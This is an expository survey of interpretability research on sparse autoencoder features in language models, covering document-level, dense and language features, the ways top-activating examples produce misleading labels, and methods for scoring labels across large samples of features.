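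Researchers using early sparse autoencoders found similar units in the residual stream. In 2023, Logan Riggs reported a feature for German and one for Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, in a small Pythia model. Stack Exchange pages in the Pile open with "Q:". Riggs deleted the tokens of a passage one at a time and measured the Stack Exchange feature's activation at a later token. Deleting the "Q" lowered it sharply, so the feature depended on information that attention had carried forward from the start of the text. But the passages were only 25 tokens long, and the result is at least as consistent with a feature for text that opens with "Q:" as with one for Stack Exchange.

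### Dense features and where they come from

Some features are active far more often than a sparse autoencoder is designed to allow. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had assumed that such features were noise or a by-product of training.

Document-level features and dense features are different groups, although dense features are an obvious place to look for document-level ones. If Polish makes up 1% of the data, a feature that is on at every token of Polish text and nowhere else has a density of only 1%. A feature that is on at every noun is dense but does not follow the document.

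Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma Scope, Google's published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, and found that dense features tend to come in opposed pairs. Activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. If the quantity is 3, one feature is on at 3. If it is −2, the other is on at 2. The team scored each feature *i* by comparing its encoder row **e** and decoder column **d** with those of every other feature *j*:

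sᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ) × cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ)

Two features that point in nearly opposite directions have two cosines near −1, so their score, the product of the cosines, is near 1. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the team checked and found none. Most features active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

To test whether training itself produces dense features, the team trained an autoencoder on the model's last layer, deleted the directions covered by its dense features from the activation vectors, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, the new autoencoder should have developed some, but it developed almost none. When the team instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and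 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

This is good evidence that the density comes from the residual stream, but it doesn't show that each dense feature matches something the model represents separately. Because dense features are so often active together, an autoencoder could learn directions that span the right subspace without individually matching the ones the model uses.

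The team sorted dense features into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the features follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | One of the main ideas of the current text | Steering changes the topic as intended in over 75% of cases |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 20% of the encoder row lies in those directions |
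| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts activation well (an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) |
| PCA | The direction in which activation vectors vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Some nullspace features help determine how confident the model's predictions are. Removing one of them made the predictions more confident, mostly through the final rescaling step.

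Early layers have features for word class and for position in a sentence or paragraph, middle layers have the context-binding features, and the last layers have features that shape the output. In the last layer, nullspace features make up 40% of the dense features and alphabet features 20%. The retraining test used only that layer, so it provides little evidence about the context-binding features, which matter most here. The six classes together cover less than half of all dense features.

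In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a model's MLP layers compute. They offer plausible interpretations for six, including content words, commas, newlines and places where a sentence might end. They found no opposed pairs and note there is no logical reason to expect them in a transcoder. Most of the interpretations concern grammar and tokenization, which is more evidence that a feature can be active very often without following the document.

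### Features whose meaning changes with the document

Context-binding features, one of the six classes, stay on for long runs of consecutive tokens, which is unusual even for a dense feature. A feature active on a random 20% of tokens would have an average run of 1.25 tokens. During their long runs, context-binding features respond to different subjects in different texts. In one document, a feature in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference. The active feature of the pair often changed when the text moved from one subject to the other.

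Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain the layer-12 feature from five examples at a time. When all five came from one document, the model gave specific explanations, such as the band Greta Van Fleet or the effect of trauma on children's mental health. When they came from different documents, it gave vague ones, such as "references to specific, named entities".

This contrast proves little on its own, because any excerpts from one document will share a subject. The team therefore tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of a pair had been active. Gemma then continued the passage once normally, once steered towards the first feature and once steered towards the second. To steer it, the team removed the part of its activations that lay along the pair's directions, then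 added the chosen feature at twice its earlier activation in that passage. Another language model judged which set of phrases each continuation resembled more.

When steering changed the verdict for one pair in layer 13, the change went the intended way 81.5% of the time. If steering had no systematic effect, this would happen roughly half the time by chance. For the eleven best pairs, the judge called only 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when it used phrases from the same document, compared with 53% to 80% when it used phrases from other documents.

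On this evidence, the team suggests that such a pair works like a register, a slot that marks which of a text's current subjects is active. The direction would then work much like "the former" and "the latter" in prose, and the model would have to use the earlier text to determine what each stands for. An attention head could do this by attending to earlier tokens where the same feature was on, though the team did not trace any such circuit.

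The comparison between documents is weaker than it looks. A continuation of the casino article will be about the casino whichever way the team steers it, so it won't resemble phrases about healthcare. The judge would find many of these cases unclear even if the feature had a fixed but abstract meaning, such as "background facts" rather than "current events". The team says it can't easily rule out a general property that nobody has managed to describe.

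Whether a context-binding feature is monosemantic depends on what counts as a concept. The feature follows one subject in each document, but across documents its subjects (casinos, healthcare, a rock band) look as mixed as those of the polysemantic neuron that fires on citations and Korean. That neuron, however, responds to the same few things in every document. The feature could be monosemantic if "the subject now being discussed, out of the two this text is about" is a concept.

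This kind of feature does not currently meet the practical standard of Bricken and colleagues, which is a description that stays accurate across varied text. The register description can't be used to predict which of two subjects will activate which feature in a new document, and if the model assigns subjects to features arbitrarily, no fixed label could predict it either. For example, the label "casinos" fits the layer-12 feature in one article but would be wrong for nearly every other.

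### Language as the clearest case

Features for a particular language, such as Polish, are the best-supported document-level features in ordinary sparse autoencoders, because they keep the same meaning from one document to the next and anyone can check whether a text is in that language.

To find features specific to one language, *LangFIR* takes 100 sentences in that language and keeps every feature that is on in all of them. It then generates random token sequences of about the same lengths and discards every feature that is also on in all of those. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all the candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language. Many of the discarded features respond to punctuation, whitespace or patterns of symbols. The strongest remaining feature for each language was close to zero on text in the other four languages tested, although the English feature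 was close to zero even on English.

The causal test was the directional removal described earlier, which harmed little besides the target language. The damage was generally larger in later layers.

A detector for common Polish words could pass all of these tests. The filter requires a feature to be active on at least one token in each sentence, and random sequences will rarely contain the right Polish words. Removing the detector would mainly harm the model's Polish. The better evidence against this explanation is a test by Deng and colleagues, in which putting Spanish text before nouns from other languages made the Spanish feature more active on those nouns. The increase was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, possibly because French is closer to Spanish.

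*Qwen-Scope* examined cases where a model switches into Chinese when it shouldn't. On average, the value that determines the Chinese feature's activation rises before the first Chinese token appears. There is no Chinese word yet for the feature to respond to, so it seems to reflect the language of the text to come. Subtracting the feature's direction at the final layer, on the token just before the switch, made these switches less frequent, and larger subtractions reduced them more. Subtracting the feature for an unrelated language did almost nothing, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the vector.

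However, the signal that determines a model's output language is not always found in a few features. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied translation in Gemma 3 4B. They took the residual stream vector at the last token of a prompt that asks for English and copied it into a run that should produce another language. From about layer 16 of 34, this switched most outputs to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence, or an average over many sentences, worked equally well, so the copied vector carried a general signal for English.

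They then tried to get the same result with sparse features. They selected three to seven language features per layer, checked each by hand, and removed those for the original language, added those for English, or did both. Copying or adding whole vectors put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, while the feature interventions left the share at its normal 0% to 5%, even at four times the strength. A poor autoencoder probably doesn't explain the failure, since the one they used reconstructed Gemma's vectors closely.

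Closely related languages gave the opposite pattern. In layers 24 and 25, fifty features accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between vectors for pairs such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, yet no intervention on the features changed the output language. Copying the whole vector switched the language in only 6% to 7% of outputs, so the model may store the choice of language at other token positions. Qian and Scherrer changed one position in one layer at a time, and they caution that a failure there doesn't mean the signal is absent elsewhere.

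Qian and Scherrer also found no feature specific to one language in Llama 3.1 8B, where *LangFIR* had found several. *LangFIR* averaged over the tokens of ordinary sentences, while Qian and Scherrer read a single colon at the end of a prompt, where the Llama autoencoders reconstructed the vector poorly. A language feature can appear reliably across a text's sentences but be missing at the token where the model is about to choose a language.

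### Syntax that looks like subject matter

With categories less sharply defined than language, it is easier to mistake a token-level feature for one that follows the document. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* applied published autoencoders with 24,576 features to GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. Its 70 invented texts were split evenly between seven categories, including mathematics, Python code, web addresses and casual conversation. For each category, the study took the five features with the highest peak activation and scored each one:

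score = texts in the category where it exceeds 5 − texts outside the category where it exceeds 5

Every category had a feature with a positive score in all four layers examined. But activations on individual tokens showed that the "mathematics" feature responded to symbols such as + and =, including in Python code. The "Python" feature responded to closing brackets, colons and keywords such as "for", and also to brackets in mathematics.

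This is weak evidence about features in general. The post is a self-described learning exercise, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models. A positive score is also easy to get, since a feature that exceeds the threshold on one text in its category and none outside it scores 1. Choosing candidates by their peak activation favours features that spike on one symbol over those that stay moderately active through a passage. The study does show that a feature can pick out a category of text without representing the text's subject.

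Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They looked for features that follow how story-like a passage is, using short passages from 18 genres, each rated from 1 to 5. Across GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found 4,435 features whose average activation over a passage had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with its rating. Some had fitting labels, such as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", but a Gemma feature labeled "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86.

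The causal test doesn't settle what these features follow. Removing the selected features from a model raised its loss more on passages with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, while removing equally many random features showed almost no such pattern. But if stories contain more sentence endings than essays do, removing features for sentence endings would also raise the loss more on stories. The random features weren't matched for how often they are active, so many may have been inactive. The correlation between activation and rating was also much weaker within a genre, at 0.34 to 0.45 for historical texts and 0.10 to 0.21 for fables, whose ratings vary little, so some of the overall correlation may reflect differences between genres.

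### Common words, formats and positions

A feature that is active throughout a document may be responding to, for example, common words rather than the document's language or subject. Average activation can't distinguish these cases. A feature with an activation of 5 on every tenth token and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one with a constant activation of 0.5, but the first could be responding to a single frequent word. Plotting the activations token by token shows this if the word is rare enough to leave gaps. A plot helps less with a feature that responds to several dozen common German words, because ordinary German text has few stretches without them.

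Formats are harder to separate from content, because in most datasets each source has its own format. Nearly every Stack Exchange page in the Pile opens the same way, so a feature that responds to the opening and a feature that responds to the website would look the same on that data.

A feature that tracks position in a text can also be mistaken for one that tracks its subject. Sun and colleagues found features in every part of Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of the text. Such a feature might be on through the second half of every long document and off in short ones. If the legal texts in a sample are long and the recipes short, it will look like a feature for law. A small change to the text can rule out one such explanation. The team's paragraph features correlated with the distance from the last newline, but when the team inserted extra newlines in the middle of paragraphs,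 the features did not respond to them and continued to follow the real paragraph breaks. Word-injection tests apply the same idea to vocabulary by taking the words that activate a feature most strongly and inserting them into text on another subject.

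## How top-activating examples become labels, and how they mislead

A dictionary of 100,000 features needs 100,000 labels, so researchers usually have a language model write each label from the feature's top-activating examples. Several details of this procedure bias the labels towards describing words rather than documents.

### From corpus to label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical version:

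1. Run a corpus through the model and record the feature's activation at every token. They used 10 million tokens of web text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens.
2. Rank the stretches of text by activation, then take either the strongest ones or a sample from the whole range.
3. Cut a short window around the active tokens. Theirs were 32 tokens long.
4. Mark the active tokens. They put double angle brackets around them and listed each token's activation below the example.
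5. Ask a person or a language model for the common property. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 examples per feature and told it to write one short description, without listing alternatives.

This costs about $200 for a million features. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a different version in *SAEVerbalizer* to check existing labels. They gave a model up to 12 examples per feature, each extending up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak, and marked only the peak and other tokens with at least 60% of its activation.

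These choices can produce a misleading label. Suppose a feature follows whether a text is a legal document. In a contract of 2,000 tokens, its activation is 8 at each of the four occurrences of "hereby" and 3 everywhere else. The word accounts for 32 of the contract's 6,020 units of activation, or about 0.5%. Because the activation always peaks at "hereby", every top example contains that word. The 60% rule marks only tokens with an activation of at least 4.8, so "hereby" is the only word marked. The surrounding text varies, with a clause about rent in one window and a clause about shares in another. The obvious label is therefore "the word 'hereby'", which fits every example but misses about 99.5% of the activation.

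Marking every active token would help, because the marks would cover the whole window and the model might label the feature "legal language". But a 32-token window still wouldn't show whether the feature follows the document or only the sentence, since a passage from a contract looks the same when a novel quotes it. Paulo and colleagues expect their procedure to do badly on features that are active over longer contexts, and leave those for future work. Changing the window length barely changed their labels' average score, but a few long-range features would hardly affect an average over hundreds.

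The 256-token pieces can also hide features altogether. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, the share fell to 5%. Presumably, some of the missing features need more preceding text than a 256-token piece contains.

Labels can also be too broad, usually because they name a word but leave out its context. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high because the scoring method mostly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the unit was active and barely penalized them for covering other cases. According to the paper, this problem is likely to get worse as larger dictionaries produce more specific features.

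People also leave the setting out of labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examines a published set of human-written labels for features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Several features share the label "plural nouns", although the annotators noted that one is active in algebra and another in scientific text. These are token-in-context features, but their labels describe only the tokens. Across the whole set, knowing a feature's label left about as much uncertainty over which feature it was as a choice among seven features.

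### The BERT illusion

A label can describe the top examples perfectly and still be wrong about the unit. The best-known demonstration predates the work on sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector at the special token that starts BERT's input, and they called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron.

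They collected vectors for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron and corpus, they took the ten sentences with the highest values. They did the same for random directions in the vector space, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared property in each set. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was a top ten or a random draw.

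| Type of set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were clear, but they changed with the corpus. On Quora, neuron 221 activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, it was sentences about historical events that open with a date, such as one about a British pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, it was sentences in which characters take something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have been confident in a label that didn't fit the other two.

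The team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average may come from fewer neurons than the 25 the paper reports. The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so the total looks more like 25 sets of sentences than 25 neurons that the team tested on every corpus.

The annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, although there is no reason to think that BERT uses a direction picked at random. A pattern in ten top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

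Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could distinguish the corpora using their sentence vectors, so the top sentences from two corpora come from different regions of the vector space and may not resemble each other.

This explains why the patterns differ, and a second cause explains why they appear at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a subject or a form. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. The illusion remained when the team left these sentences out, so outliers can't be the whole explanation.

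The third cause is the annotators. Individual annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, which suggests that some of them saw patterns too readily.

The paper also distinguishes three ways in which the vectors might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- **Global:** there is a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
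- **Dataset-level:** there is such a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local:** mathematical sentences form a cluster, and no direction leads to more of them in general.

Only a global concept supports a label that will hold on new kinds of text. (The term is unrelated to document-level features: "dataset-level" limits where a label is valid, not how much text the concept covers.)

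To find out which kinds BERT contains, the team sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once, so BERT has some global directions, but most trends did not hold in all four.

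### Does the illusion affect features?

These experiments used neurons and random directions in sentence vectors, so they are only indirect evidence of how reliable labels for sparse autoencoder features are. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so it has ten top-activating sentences in any corpus, even an irrelevant one. Feature labels should be less prone to this problem because a feature is off at most tokens, and an Arabic feature can stay off throughout a corpus without Arabic.

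A document-level feature could also get different labels from different corpora while following a single concept. The invented legal feature might peak at "hereby" in contracts and at "plaintiff" in court rulings. Someone who compared the two resulting labels could wrongly conclude that the feature is polysemantic.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis on token-level vectors, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full design on sparse autoencoder features. The closest work is by Paulo and colleagues, who compared labels for Gemma 2 9B features based on two large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. When another model used the labels to pick out the texts on which a feature was active, its median accuracy was 74% with RedPajama and 76% with the Pile.

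This comparison is reassuring about the quality of the labels, but it doesn't test for the illusion. Labels from the two collections work about equally well, but a feature could still get a different label from each. In BERT, each corpus also gave clear patterns, but the patterns disagreed. The two collections are also broad mixtures of text, so they differ much less than Quora questions and novels do.

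Researchers can also compare a feature's label with the categories in a labelled dataset, which someone else has defined. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the features that best separated the classes in a range of such datasets. Some had fitting labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to female individuals" helped to identify whether a historical figure was male. Others had incorrect labels, and some had no apparent connection with the subject of the dataset.

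### Reading only the peak

Even within one corpus, a label based only on a feature's strongest activations can also mislead, because the feature may look monosemantic there and mixed at weaker activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues studied is an example.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a feature that helps a model repeat the word "board". If "chalk board" has appeared earlier in a text, the feature is active at the next "chalk", where "board" is likely to follow. It stays off at a "chalk" with no earlier "board", even when the model confidently predicts "board". Nearly all the examples with high activations fit this description, but the researchers found many apparent false positives at lower activations. Some of these were looser repetitions that their automatic test had missed. The researchers found that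 genuine cases account for most of the feature's total activation, so they don't consider the weak activations a serious objection to the label.

A short window can also hide the earlier text that this feature depends on. If the earlier "chalk board" is 100 tokens back, a 32-token window leaves it out, and the feature will look like one for words that come before "board".

Examples that activate a feature more weakly sometimes show the wider context. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image model whose strongest activations come from images of a tennis ball. Images with lower activations often show no clear ball, but they do show a green surface with lines like a court's. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would label the feature "tennis ball" and miss the court. This is one feature in a different kind of model,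 but as in the "hereby" example, the strongest activations show something small and the weaker ones show its setting.

One remedy is to sample examples from the whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues compared this with using only the top examples and found that neither is always better. For one feature, the top examples gave a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample gave a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on the text-picking test rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the top examples gave a sensible label about food, with 89% accuracy. The wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing.

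Overall, labels written from the top examples had higher specificity and lower sensitivity, and they did worst on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing labels only on top examples, as many earlier studies had done, would hide this.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, built a test for this weakness. They give a language model a label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and have it rank the texts by activation. They checked the test on 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a second label that swapped the high and middle cases. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features. On tests that check only whether a feature is on or off, it scored higher for at most 22, because both labels correctly describe when the feature is on.

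They then tested over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders, and compared the quarter of features that make up the largest share of total activation with the rest. The model ordered all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for these dominant features and 64.1% of the time for the others, where guessing would give about 17%. The gap was small, and not significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder. Even so, the features with the most influence on the reconstruction were not easier to label in this test.

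*SAEVerbalizer* reports much worse results, even for top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues read the top examples for 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B and saw no coherent pattern for 155 of them (77.5%). Of the other 45, they judged the published label accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the 200 features therefore had both a clear pattern and a label judged accurate.

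These figures come from a single dictionary of 262,000 features and one team's judgement. They also don't show that 77.5% of the features are polysemantic. If a feature follows a document's genre and peaks at a different word each time, its top examples will look unrelated to anyone looking for a shared local pattern.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes giving each feature several labels. The method samples texts from a range of high activation levels, groups them by meaning, and labels each group separately. This suits a feature that follows several concepts. But the researcher fixes the number of groups beforehand, so a feature that follows a single word across many subjects will also get several labels. The method samples only from the upper part of the activation range, so it can still miss what happens at weak activations.

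### Labels in a structured language

Some recent work leaves the examples alone and changes the form of the label. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small language for labels, modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search for patterns in text. They surveyed thousands of features and added components until they could describe every feature they had looked at. The main components are:

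| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Any word or phrase from a category of meaning | "red", "blue" |
| Context | One of the patterns above, but only in a certain kind of text | A color word in political text, as in "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

A label can also join components in sequence, list alternatives, or make a part optional. The format requires the writer to specify whether the label describes a word ("the"), a category, or a word in a particular setting ("the" in mathematics), which ordinary labels often leave unclear.

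Boggust and colleagues tested their structured labels on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. In automatic tests, these were about as accurate as ordinary labels, although the statistical evidence for this was firm on only some measures. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. When the team generated labels for the same feature from different samples of its examples, the structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the standard methods.

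In a study with 24 AI experts and 12 features, participants read a label, then wrote three phrases they expected to activate the feature and one near miss they expected not to. For nine of the features, they separated the two at least as well with structured labels as with the other labels. One exception was a feature that activates on days of the week in full sentences. Its structured label was only "days of the week". As a result, many participants wrote "Monday" by itself, which barely activated the feature.

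The labels still come from ten top examples, so the new format doesn't fix the problem of judging a feature only by its strongest activations. The format also makes it hard to describe document-level features, such as one that is active throughout legal text. The natural description would be "every token, in a legal document", but a context component has to contain a pattern for particular words, and the format has no component for "any word at all".

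### Labels from a feature's direction

Another approach does without examples when it writes the label. The method that Meng and colleagues developed, also called SAEVerbalizer, adds a feature's decoder direction to the internal vectors of a language model and trains the model to describe in words what was added. The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with an unfinished sentence about the "target concept". At the last few tokens of the prompt, the method changes each vector **h** to

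**h**′ = **h** + α*n***v**

where **v** is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, *n* is the average length of the vectors at those tokens, and α is usually 0.2. The layers after this point are the only ones that training changes.

Once trained, the model can label a new feature without processing a corpus. Labels from the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, matched the published ones for 52% to 56% of randomly sampled features that had passed a quality filter, compared with 1% to 3% before training. The autoencoder's training prioritizes features near the start of the dictionary, and agreement for those was 80.5%. For randomly sampled features at a much later layer, it was only about 25%. The method also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training.

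Agreement between the model's label and the published one doesn't mean that the label is correct, because the published labels come from top examples. In a few cases where they disagreed, the model's label looked more precise. For one feature, the published label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the model's label was "forever", which was the peak token in every example.

The filter is a serious limitation for document-level features. Another language model selects the labels for training and testing, under instructions not to reward a label that describes only the broad topic or the whole sentence. This is a sensible way to remove vague labels, but it would also remove "legal document" for a feature that does follow legal documents. A model trained on the remaining labels has few chances to learn document-level ones, and the tests would not reveal this because their labels are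 filtered in the same way.

### Labels from the weights

Liu and Deng label a feature with a list of tokens, without using examples or a language model. They compare the feature's encoder row with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find the tokens that should turn the feature on, and they use its logit weights to find the tokens it makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

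This can help with features that are hard to describe from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, the decoder directions of about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models are semantic. For the smaller model, the share ranged from 10% with strict thresholds to 50% with loose ones.

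In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers matched particular input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of features that promoted a coherent set of output tokens rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. This is roughly what you would expect if attention gradually adds context to the vectors, because comparing a feature with raw token embeddings can't detect that context.

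To get causal evidence, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the token each one promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list of tokens. This usually changed the logit by about 0.1 or less.

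A feature that fails their test may still have a clear meaning. The test favours tokens that are variants of one word, such as "trust" and "distrust". A feature for Polish text might promote ten common Polish words with dissimilar spellings, and would then probably fail. The share of semantic features is therefore a better measure of how many features are tied to particular words than of how many follow one concept.

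Neither a list of tokens nor a set of examples would reveal what some features do. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should strongly affect these vectors in the next layer, then removed them. Removing a feature that affects queries had a median effect on the head's attention at least 43 times that of removing a comparable feature. For features that affect keys, the effect was at least 9 times as large. A feature that affects keys makes later positions attend more to its own position, so it could help carry information about a document forward through the text, although Liu and Deng did not test this.

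## Scoring labels across large samples of features

A label is a guess until someone tests it on text its writer did not use. Researchers also test labels on random samples of features to try to estimate what share of a whole dictionary is interpretable.

### A blinded rating

Bricken and colleagues made an early estimate by hand. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid judging units only by their strongest activations, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and Jermyn rated intervals separately. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. For each unit he first formed an interpretation from its activations at all levels and the tokens it promotes, then gave points:

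| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly active tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, does the size of their effects set them apart? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question is about promoted tokens that don't fit, and a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has none. The team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

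The sample was small, and the only rater was an author. The team also left out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features, which were active on fewer than one example in a million or on none. The rubric penalizes document-level features only slightly. A very broad interpretation, such as "English prose", could lose all three points for specificity and still score 11 out of 14.

### Predicting activations from the label

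Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the process for neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron from examples of its activations. A model then used the label to predict the neuron's activation at every token in new text. In this method, called simulation scoring, the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

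Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 use feature labels to predict activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. Thirty examples came from across the feature's activation range, ten were random text, and twenty showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts. These last twenty make the test stricter about context. For example, if a feature responds to "the" in mathematics, the label "the" would wrongly predict activity in most of them. Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons.

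In a second test, Claude used the same labels to judge whether a feature promotes a given token. Half the tokens were strongly promoted and half were random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. Claude had seen each feature's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the label. The test left those ten out, but the next fifty may often resemble them.

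The mix of examples strongly affects simulation scores. When the team weighted the examples by how common they are in real text, nearly all the weight fell on random text, where a feature is almost always off. Many features then scored close to zero, because a few false alarms outweighed all the correct predictions.

### Detection, fuzzing and intruders

Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads a label and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

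Suppose a feature is active only on "the" in mathematical text. The test uses five windows of mathematics in which the feature is active and five random windows of other text in which it is inactive. Four of the random windows contain "the". Fuzzing marks "the" in the mathematical windows and some other word in the random ones. The score is the average of the share of active windows that the judge accepts and the share of inactive windows that it rejects.

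| Label | Detection score | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| "The word *the*" | (100% + 20%) / 2 = 60% | 100% |
| "Mathematical text" | 100% | 100% |
| "*The* in mathematical text" | 100% | 100% |

Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests because a label that names a common token but leaves out its context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, as in the first row. The second row is more worrying. The label "mathematical text" wrongly describes the feature as document-level, yet it gets full marks if the judge accepts any marked word in a mathematical passage. Exposing the mistake would require mathematical windows in which the feature is off, and random sampling rarely supplies them. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

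People also rated how well 81 labels fitted the text. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with scores from fuzzing, 0.60 with those from simulation and 0.59 with those from detection.

A poor score on any of these tests might be due to the label rather than the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the label. They show a judge five short examples. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The judge has to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

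The two researchers did this themselves for 56 features of the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored lower, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones.

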